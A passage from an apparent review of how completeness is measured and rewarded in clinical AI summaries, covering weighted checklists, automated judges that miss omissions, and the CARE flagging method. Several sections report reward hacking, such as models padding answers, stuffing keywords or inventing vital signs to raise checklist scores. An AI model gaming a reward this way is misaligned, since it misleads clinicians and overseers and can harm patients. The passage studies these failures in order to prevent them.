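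This approach suits a doctor who is trying to explain the patient's symptoms, but it may undervalue incidental findings. Pain in the right side is likely to suggest diagnoses such as a kidney stone or appendicitis, and a lung nodule is not evidence for or against either, so omitting it would probably lower the score by 0.1 points. If GPT-4 included lung cancer among the diagnoses, the nodule might be the only fact supporting it, in which case omitting it would lower the score by 1 point. Drug allergies have a similar problem because they usually affect the treatment and not the diagnosis.

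Schumacher and colleagues tested the method on role-played visits. GPT-4's summaries omitted 3.7 facts on average, with a total penalty of 2.4, and GPT-3.5's omitted 5.6, with a total penalty of 3.6. The average omission was therefore about equally serious for both models, at roughly 0.65 points. The only support for the weights is the researchers' own reading of ten conversations, rather than a measured rate of agreement with clinicians.

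Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight facts for general questions, such as requests for a biography. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

where α and β set how much each rating counts. The facts with the highest scores form the fact list, and recall weights each one by its importance. The researchers found that models cover highly important facts better than the full set of relevant facts. No clinicians took part, so the result says little about whether models would cover critical findings equally well.

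Salience is a poor guide to incidental findings, which are not central to the patient's stay. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If the model gave the kidney stone a 5 on both scales and the nodule a 2, the stone's importance would be 1 and the nodule's 0.25. The weights would make it easier to omit the nodule. For clinical use, the model would need to rate something closer to the harm an omission could cause. Even those ratings may be unreliable, because Fox and colleagues found that models often disagree about importance.

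### Do unweighted checklists hide critical omissions?

An unweighted checklist gives Summary C a high score, 8 out of 10, even though the summary omits the one finding that needs action. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, acknowledges that equal weights do not reflect how serious different errors are.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) review existing rubrics in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and conclude that omitting a safety-critical item should cap the score, but they have not tested such a cap. Their main clinical evidence that unweighted checklists hide dangerous omissions comes from *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026).

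In that experiment, clinicians wrote five difficult cases, such as a burst abdominal artery at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. For each case, a clinician drafted an ideal answer and divided it into criteria with weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed the weights. Experts then judged which criteria each of three models met.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
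|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

All of the models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. For example, no model used a falling blood marker as evidence that a patient no longer had excess fluid. Ismail and colleagues call the pattern an inversion of clinical priority, because the models met nearly all of the trivial criteria but fewer than half of the critical ones.

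The table supports a weaker conclusion. Only ten criteria were trivial, and the models did about as badly on criteria with weights of 3 and 4 as on the critical ones. No model met 55 of the critical criteria (51%), but 33 of those came from one very hard case. Without that case, the share falls to 31%. The researchers also kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, which guaranteed low scores.

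Weighting the criteria also made little difference here. Across all 184 criteria, the three models met 33%, 36% and 45% by simple count, and 31%, 34% and 43% by weight. The two totals are close because most of the criteria were critical. Ismail and colleagues do not compare weighted with unweighted checklists, so Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo draw a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Their argument makes more sense for summaries like C, which have a single critical fact among many ordinary ones.

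The experiment provides some evidence that models can apply such a rubric. Each of three models gave the same verdict as the expert on 93% to 95% of the judgments. These percentages may be slightly high, because the clinicians reconsidered any verdict that at least two of the models disputed, and the percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The cases also tested clinical reasoning, which is harder than repeating a finding already in the record.

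### Training on weighted checklists

Developers already train medical models on weighted checklists. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. GRPO then rewards answers that satisfy them. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a set of simulated consultations, each patient has a list of criteria labeled Critical, Important or Nice-to-have. But the case score is the mean across the criteria, so a Critical label may not make a criterion count for more. A model could also score well by saying less, because ending the conversation early would satisfy every criterion about avoiding a mistake. To prevent this, the developers assign a fixed score of 1 to all criteria when the model ends the conversation early.

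The best evidence on whether weights protect critical items during training comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which concerns medical advice rather than summaries. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a weighted sum of checklist criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage (its score on checklists of the same kind) and appropriateness (its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right). Another language model did the scoring.

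| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by half and the answers became about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in text.

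The researchers traced the cause by editing 300 answers from the untrained model and rescoring them. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention something easy and score much higher. Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers prevented the loss of appropriateness.

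Grouping the criteria worked better. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. Improving on one criterion therefore adds little unless the answer is likely to satisfy the others, and meeting the last missing criterion earns the whole group's weight. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The grouped version recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness, but its answers remained less appropriate than the untrained model's. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, exactly the amount that naming an extra item added.

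Grouping could help summaries too, but the scores depend heavily on which facts are grouped together. Suppose a developer groups the kidney stone patient's facts by how she arrived (facts 1 to 3), her kidney function (4), her CT scan (5 and 6) and her treatment and recovery (7 to 10). If the nodule keeps its weight of 5, A scores 10/14, or 0.71, and C scores 7/14, or 0.50. If the developer moves her normal kidney function into the same group as the scan, A falls to 4/14, or 0.29, because it doesn't mention her kidney function. C stays at 0.50 and now scores higher than A. Developers should therefore group only facts that a doctor needs together.

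A summarizer may be less prone to this problem than a model that gives advice. Recommending the right urgent action takes clinical judgment, but a summarizer only has to mention a nodule that is already in the radiology report, which is almost as easy as mentioning the stone. Because the difference in difficulty is smaller, a weight on the nodule should have more effect.

### Completeness and keywords in radiology rewards

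*Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained HiMed, a model that writes radiology reports from X-rays, with a reward that includes a completeness score. A language model compares each generated report with the radiologist's and gives it up to 1 point each for accuracy, relevance and completeness. The completeness score falls when the report omits a significant finding. The rest of the reward covers wording, format and medical keywords. This part has all the weight at the start of training, but its weight falls steadily to 0.1 as the weight on the language model's scores rises to 0.9.

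The keyword bonus resembles a checklist of important findings, but its terms come from a standard radiology vocabulary and material for the US medical licensing exam, not from a list of findings that need action. Each term in the report adds a small fixed amount to the bonus, up to a limit, whether or not the patient has the finding, so an invented nodule would count as much as a real one.

Early in training, the model wrote a report that described cloudy areas throughout the lungs but also said the lungs were clear. Its diagnosis of pneumonia and heart failure did not match the radiologist's report. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model added medical terms to earn more points. The report became coherent once the language model's scores had more weight.

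Adding scores for accuracy, relevance and completeness improved overlap with the radiologists' wording from 0.258 to 0.271 on the largest dataset in the comparison. The experiment added all three at once, so it cannot show whether the completeness score reduced omissions. The three scores are also summed, so a higher relevance score can offset a missed finding.

### Missing items and stock phrases

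A fixed checklist cannot include every finding that might matter. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist of 25 unweighted yes-or-no questions for the assessment and plan section of visit notes, based on clinicians' comments on about 22,000 visits documented by an AI scribe. Deleting sentences or whole sections from good notes lowered their scores, and in 109 pairs of notes, the ones that experts preferred scored higher on average.

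Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that apply to every visit so that scores would be comparable, which rules out a question about a lung nodule. One of their examples is whether the note gives a follow-up plan and timeline for each problem. Summary C might pass this check if it were a note, because it never lists the nodule as a problem and so would not be marked down for lacking a plan for it.

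Stock phrases can satisfy other questions, such as whether the note documents that the patient understands and agrees with the plan. A model could pass every time by adding "The patient understands and agrees" to every note. If nobody discussed this during the visit, a note that correctly left it out would fail. A checking model may even give a high score when the required information is absent, which *MetaRubric* (2026) describes as "vacuous credit".

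A model can therefore cover most of a checklist and still produce poor content. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo cite a test by Ruan and colleagues that used long expert documents. Models covered more than two-thirds of checklist items on average, but the best model's F1 was 33.4%, and coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. Similarly, a penalty for omissions made a chest X-ray model complete its whole checklist but did not detectably improve its ability to distinguish right statements from wrong ones.

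### A completeness reward that led to invented vital signs

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained Qwen3-4B to write visit notes, using a completeness checklist as the reward. A larger model, the auditor, gave each note 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements: the main complaint, history of the illness, review of symptoms, past history and medications, vital signs, examination, test results, assessment, and plan. The checklist did not include allergies. The reward was the total divided by 18. The auditor had the transcript but was instructed to score only whether the note documented each element, not whether the contents were true.

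In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a breathing rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen level of 98%. The auditor gave the note 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for a physician reviewer, rated the note's quality at 0.5 out of 1 and counted 6 invented vital signs and 12 unsupported claims.

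Only 1 of 64 notes from the untrained model contained three or more invented vital signs. After a single training run with the original checklist, 15 of 64 did, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.528.

The researchers tried to repair the checklist before training by having another model rewrite it after seeing eight notes with scores from both the auditor and the reviewer. If one ordinary note in 64 has the problem, there is a nearly 90% chance that none of the eight will show it. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore proposed envelope sampling. They first train a trial copy of the model on the flawed checklist, so that it learns to exploit the flaw. They then draw the eight notes from that copy, using a method that makes its less typical notes somewhat more likely to be chosen than they otherwise would be. The original model then trains on the repaired checklist. The table shows averages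 over three runs.

| Version | Original auditor's completeness score | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Checklist repaired with ordinary notes | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Checklist repaired with envelope samples | 0.852 | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest completeness score produced the worst notes. Envelope sampling kept fabrications rare, but the quality score was only 0.007 higher than before training, too little to count as an improvement. All the quality scores came from a language model, so it is uncertain whether physicians would agree.

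The rewritten checklists from one run suggest why the two repairs differed. The checklist based on ordinary notes included a warning against inventing vital signs, but it generally limited an element with a false claim to 1 point and gave 0 to a note with no vital signs, so inventing them could still raise the score. The checklist based on envelope samples gave 0 for any invented set of numbers. After the same amount of training in that run, 13 of 64 notes contained three or more invented vital signs with the first checklist, and none did with the second.

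Even the better checklist gives no points for test results when the visit included none, so an accurate note can lose points. A checklist drawn from each patient's own record would avoid this by leaving out tests that were not ordered.

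## Why automated judges miss omissions

A completeness reward works only if omissions can be detected. Developers often use a judge for this, a language model that reads the source and the summary and assesses the whole summary at once. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a test of such judges alongside their census of AI scribes. The judges usually detected added or altered facts, but they did little better than chance at detecting missing ones.

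Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject. They work at Composo, which develops evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested comes from its product. They also designed the detection pipeline they recommend. They released the test notes, prompts and judgments, so other researchers can check the results.

### Notes with one planted error

The test needed notes known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues made them from 117 consultations of the same kinds as those in the census. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list. The researchers then used the list to correct and complete the consultation's note.

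The researchers made 500 pairs from these notes, each with a complete note and a copy in which one fact was removed, added or altered. The main test used 495 pairs, of which 293 had an omission and 202 had an addition or alteration.

Removing a fact entirely was difficult because clinical notes are repetitive, and almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every mention of a fact, their checks rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally, so they also included partial removals. Of the 293 omissions, 150 left no trace of the fact, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

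### Eight judges

The eight judge designs varied in what the judge checked, how it answered, and how many times it was asked. In the table, the columns for pairs give the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note shown alone.

| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered fact | Pairs: omitted fact | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
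|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
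| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The poor results in the first four rows are unsurprising, because those judges were not told to look for omissions. The other four were, and they still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Two of them flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also almost a third of the complete notes. The best design did somewhat better on critical omissions, at 0.683.

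Fox and colleagues ran all eight designs on the same GPT model, with reasoning turned off and short answers, to match the cost limits of typical deployments. They also tried two of the designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better of these two designs flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the complete ones. Some models are evidently better at detecting omissions than others, but both models did worse on missing facts than on added ones.

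### An absence leaves nothing to check

A judge can check an invented statement against the transcript because the statement is in the note, but an omitted fact leaves nothing in the note to check. Fox and colleagues think this is why the judges did so badly, and research outside medicine suggests the same explanation.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A short program could have found every deletion by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the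 poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects which parts of its input to use. Attention can pick out words that are present, but a gap contains none. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 83.3%. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, since a placeholder also shows where the missing lines were. A judge of clinical notes could not use placeholders, because nobody knows where the gaps are. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better on this simple task.

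In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. The models noticed wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question any answer on the list, but to find a missing one it has to work out what the full list should contain. People may not have the same weakness. In a test by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

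### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried several common ways to improve a judge. Adding completeness to the instructions raised its score on omission pairs by 0.05 on average, and so did asking it for a score instead of a yes or no. Asking eight times and combining the answers added about 0.04. With false alarms kept to 10% or less, none of these changes produced a judge that flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes.

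They also varied the wording of their own product's judge, whose prompt included a statement that omissions are not errors. When they deleted that statement, the judge flagged 13.1% of notes with an omission, down from 16.4%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so the instruction seems worth including. Even so, the judge's score on omission pairs was only 0.556.

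Next, they used GEPA, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on feedback about the prompt's mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. The best rewrite of the whole-note judge's prompt raised its pair score by only 0.004 on new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs. A rewritten prompt for a checker that looks up individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones.

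### Checking one fact at a time

Two methods worked better, and both replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts.

The first is a pipeline in which a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest. The checker then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

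The second method is a single prompt that GEPA generated in an early round. It instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt worked poorly with reasoning turned off. When the researchers let the judge reason at length, it gave most of the complete notes a perfect 10, so they could flag any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

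| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more omissions and costs less, but a clinician who receives its flag has to reread the note to find the problem. The pipeline might instead report that the note omits the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic.

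Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On 151 pairs set aside for testing, the ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list raised this to 0.634, and requiring separate verdicts raised it to 0.786. Reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's score, to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it. But reasoning seemed to improve the detection of added and altered facts too, so the gap between those errors and omissions remained.

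Averaging the pipeline's verdicts across facts also makes omissions harder to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because each omission removes only one of about 38 facts. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions in the reserved pairs. Flagging notes with any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%.

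The pipeline may have scored well partly because it resembles the process that created the test, since both start by listing the transcript's facts. Two results make this explanation less likely. A simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts also did well, scoring 0.817 on the omission pairs in the main test. A physician on the research team also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. A reading by someone outside the team would be more convincing.

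### Facts that appear elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when the note still mentions the missing fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same as its false alarm rate. In one example, the examination section no longer records an important finding, but the doctor's overall impression still refers to it.

It is debatable whether such a note is deficient, but in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor could miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

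### Results on scribes' own notes

The thresholds did not carry over to notes written by commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on notes from their census, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no errors found. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed, because the scribes' notes generally lacked more facts than the test notes did.

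With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the single prompt still did better, but by a smaller margin. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the census, based on a rough comparison of wording.

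### Judges of medical chatbots

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in judges of chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. They tested three models with three kinds of scoring instructions on two sets of answers. The AUC, which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where random guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

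Worked examples and more detailed instructions made the judges flag more answers but never raised AUC above 0.66. Checklists did not solve the problem either. When a model had to write its own checklist for each question, AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

Even when the judge correctly marked an answer incomplete, its reason could be wrong. Among the answers that both the judge and the clinician considered incomplete, the two identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and their reasons had nothing in common in another 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice about warning signs and conditions such as preeclampsia. A model trained on that judge's scores could learn to add the wrong information. This task is harder in one respect than checking a summary, because the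 judge must determine what a good answer contains without a source document.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the reverse pattern in judges tested on replies from mental health chatbots. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of about 0.59 for omissions and 0.17 for hallucinations, and GPT-5 and o3 also scored higher on omissions than on hallucinations.

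F1 is misleading here because a judge can raise it by flagging many replies. GPT-4o-mini caught 66.7% of the omissions, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 57% of the replies without one. It caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations, with no false alarms. Its detection rate was therefore only about nine percentage points above its false-alarm rate for both kinds of error, which is poor. The replies also have no source document, so a judge cannot check a suspicious claim as it could with a clinical summary. The study therefore does not contradict the results on clinical notes.

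### Errors in reference notes

Fox and colleagues had planned to use clinicians' notes as answer keys. But when they compared 98 notes with their transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change a reader's understanding of the patient or the treatment. The notes came from two public collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 material discrepancies per note. More than half of these discrepancies were facts missing from the note. Others overstated the doctor's certainty, for example by turning "I think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

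The finding that all 98 notes were flawed depends on a strict standard applied by a single model. The notes in the first collection were also brief by design, so some of the missing facts were probably left out on purpose. Even so, a reward that takes its fact list from a human-written note, as the DocLens measure does, could inherit many errors and omissions.

### Agreement on severity

A reward that gives critical findings extra weight also needs consistent severity grades. Fox and colleagues measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

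kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two versions of the same model graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, without written guidance, and agreed on 66% of them. Their kappa was only 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. One version was consistently harsher, and graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

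The researchers then wrote a rubric. An error is critical if it could change what a clinician does next or creates a hidden risk, such as removing a reason for follow-up. An error that only makes the record worse is supporting, and anything less is peripheral.

With the rubric, two models from different developers reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. The models and most of the details differed from those in the first test, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. In a closer comparison, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

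The rubric also made the models harsher. One model graded 64% of a set of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. The physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had flagged as critical. The physician initially considered only one critical, and six after a second look with more context, though all ten mattered clinically. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 errors from the census gave the same grade for 9 and was one grade away on the other 3. A developer who caps scores for missing critical findings should therefore have clinicians check the grades first.

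### Using these checks in a reward

GRPO compares several summaries of the same source, so a judge used for training only has to rank them correctly. The scores on pairs therefore matter more for training than the detection rates. The judge that gave a single score for accuracy and completeness ranked the complete note higher in 27% of the omission pairs, lower in about 10%, and tied the two in the other 63%. If a group's summaries differ only in an omission, the model learns nothing from a tie, while a wrong ranking rewards the omission. Because correct rankings outnumber wrong ones, training would favor complete summaries over many examples, but other parts of the reward could easily outweigh such a weak signal.

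Suppose a developer subtracts 0.5 from the support score whenever a checker flags an omission. If the checker flags a share d of the summaries with an omission and a share f of the complete ones, omitting a fact raises the expected penalty by 0.5 × (d − f). For the best of the eight judges, this is 0.5 × (0.083 − 0.065), or 0.009. Adding the nodule to Summary B lowers its expected support score by 0.01, so the model would still score slightly higher by leaving it out. With the pipeline's rates, the omission would raise the expected penalty by 0.11, and including the nodule would clearly be better. The rates come from notes with planted errors, so the exact values would differ in practice.

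These results support checking one fact at a time, as rewards that compute recall from a fact list already do, including the one Jhaveri and colleagues used. The support score is still necessary, because an invented statement does not reduce the share of listed facts that a note contains. When the pipeline ranked notes by that share, it scored only 0.661 on pairs with an added or altered fact.

Checking each fact is not fully reliable either. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for hospital decisions trained with checklist rewards, used a judge whose verdicts on completeness items agreed moderately with clinicians' (kappa 0.46). Long records also make it hard to decide what belongs in the summary. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review 250 possible omissions that a pipeline of language-model judges had found in hospital courses, and only 17 were confirmed by both.

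The fact list can also be incomplete, and no later check will find a fact that is not on it. On 27 consultations for which people had already written fact lists, Fox and colleagues' extraction step found 646 of the 650 facts, but hospital records are much longer than consultations. Chen and colleagues found that models writing answer keys left out valid entries, and that training on those keys lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task where the researchers could verify every answer.

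A developer also needs evidence that does not come from the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that a judge's agreement with clinicians is not enough once its output determines which version of a system runs. The resulting change should also meet performance and harm standards that the developer set in advance, measured independently of the judge.

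## Flagging omitted findings for clinician review

A hospital that buys an AI scribe usually can't retrain it, but it can have software check each summary for omissions before a clinician signs it. The software can point the clinician to sentences in the record that the summary seems to have missed, or it can have a model add the missing content. Either method can catch an omission whether it came from the training reward, the prompt or chance.

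### How CARE chooses what to flag

CARE, short for Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation, leaves the summary unchanged and flags source sentences that are important and probably missing from it. Bedi and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Google DeepMind, use GPT-5-mini as the scoring model. It rates each source sentence as Essential, Relevant or Not Relevant, and separately as Covered, Partial or Omitted. The program requests each rating five times, converts the answers to 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages them. The result is an importance score and a missing score, and CARE flags the sentence if

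importance score ≥ τ and missing score ≥ γ

One run of the method on summaries of hospital stays used τ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Suppose the scoring model rates the sentence about the kidney stone patient's lung nodule Essential twice and Relevant three times. The sentence's importance score is then (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/5, or 0.7. Summary C doesn't mention the nodule, so the missing score should be close to 1, and CARE would flag the sentence no matter how many other facts the summary includes.

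The thresholds come from a set of labeled documents. GPT-5, a larger model, labels whether each source sentence is important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the AI summary covers it. An important sentence that the AI summary doesn't cover is a true omission. The developer then sets a target for the average share of a document's true omissions that CARE may leave unflagged, which was 15% in the main tests.

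The program tests up to 441 pairs of thresholds, starting with the most permissive pair, which flags everything, and moving toward stricter ones. It uses the labeled documents to check whether each pair meets the target with 95% confidence. It stops at the first pair that fails, then picks the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences.

This takes at least 19 labeled documents. If a pair missed more than 15% of omissions on average, the chance of seeing no misses in n documents would be below 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 19. With fewer than 19 documents, CARE flags the entire source. With 50 to 100, the number of flags is close to the number produced using the full labeled set.

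### Why both thresholds have to be set together

Suppose a record has 20 true omissions, and a developer picks an importance threshold that catches 18 of them. The miss rate is 10%, within the target. The developer then adds a coverage threshold to remove sentences that the summary already covers. If the scoring model wrongly rates 4 of those 18 as covered, CARE now misses 6 of the 20, or 30%, which is above the target.

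When Bedi and colleagues added a coverage threshold in this way, the average miss rate rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the target on all five of their datasets. Using importance alone is safe but wasteful, because the clinician has to read every important sentence, including those already in the summary. For visit conversations, it flagged 57.3% of the source instead of 29.3%.

### Omissions found and sentences flagged

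Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the documents into one set for choosing thresholds and another for testing.

| Source | Sentences per source | Omission rate | True omissions flagged | Source sentences flagged | Documents with an omission left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 9.3% | 90.4% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
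| Visit conversations | 52 | 11.4% | 88.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Hospital records (public) | 115 | 48.6% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 43.5% | 92.1% | 72.2% | 55.9% |
| Hospital records (private) | 359 | 61.0% | 90.9% | 65.7% | 93.6% |

The omission rates seem to be shares of the important sentences, not of all source sentences. In a sample of 16 public hospital records, GPT-5 labeled 574 sentences important and 279 of those (48.6%) omitted. Those 279 sentences were about 15% of all 1,808 in the sample.

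CARE found about nine in ten omissions in every collection. A radiologist would have about two flagged sentences to check, but a doctor finishing a discharge summary from the private records would have 236. About 19% of the flagged sentences in those records repeat text flagged elsewhere in the same record, because clinicians copy text from note to note.

A better summarizer does not necessarily shorten the list. When GPT-5 summarized the public hospital records, CARE still flagged 57.6% of the source. A weaker scoring model makes the list longer. Qwen3.5-4B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, had to flag 83.5% of the source to meet the target for visit conversations.

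Hallucinations take much less work to review than omissions. CARE also flags summary sentences that the source may not support, and it caught 83% to 95% of those labeled as hallucinations by flagging 8% to 24% of each summary. The target for hallucinations is also stricter because it limits the chance that a summary contains any unflagged hallucination. An equally strict target for omissions in long records would require flagging even more of the source.

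### What the guarantee leaves open for one patient

The 15% target is an average over many patients, so CARE can meet it and still miss the only omission in one patient's summary. For visit conversations and radiology findings, CARE missed every omission in the 1% of documents where it did worst. In long records the misses are spread more evenly, so most documents have at least one. CARE's average miss rate for the private hospital records was 9.1%, but 93.6% of those records had at least one omission that it did not flag.

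CARE also gives every omission the same weight, however serious. In one of the published examples, a 58-year-old man with heart failure sees his doctor after an emergency visit. CARE flagged 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation, including both true omissions. One was the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems, and the other was reassurance about his earlier cataract surgery and skin cancer removal. Neither seems likely to change his care. The method could give serious omissions more weight, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights to use.

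The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels. Two clinicians labeled 15 of the visit conversations themselves. CARE missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's, which is well over the target.

Incidental findings are a particular concern because GPT-5's importance labels depend on a human-written reference summary, and discharge summaries often leave out lung nodules. If the reference omits a nodule, GPT-5 may label it unimportant, and failing to flag it would not count as a miss. The scoring model isn't given the reference, so it could still flag the nodule. But an alternative prompt for the private hospital records instructs the scoring model to rate information as not relevant if it did not affect the diagnosis, management or discharge, which could be true of a nodule nobody acted on.

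A new hospital should label its own documents and choose new thresholds, because the guarantee assumes that future documents resemble the labeled ones. However, when Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds from each collection to the other four, the average miss rate stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases.

### Clinician reviews with and without flags

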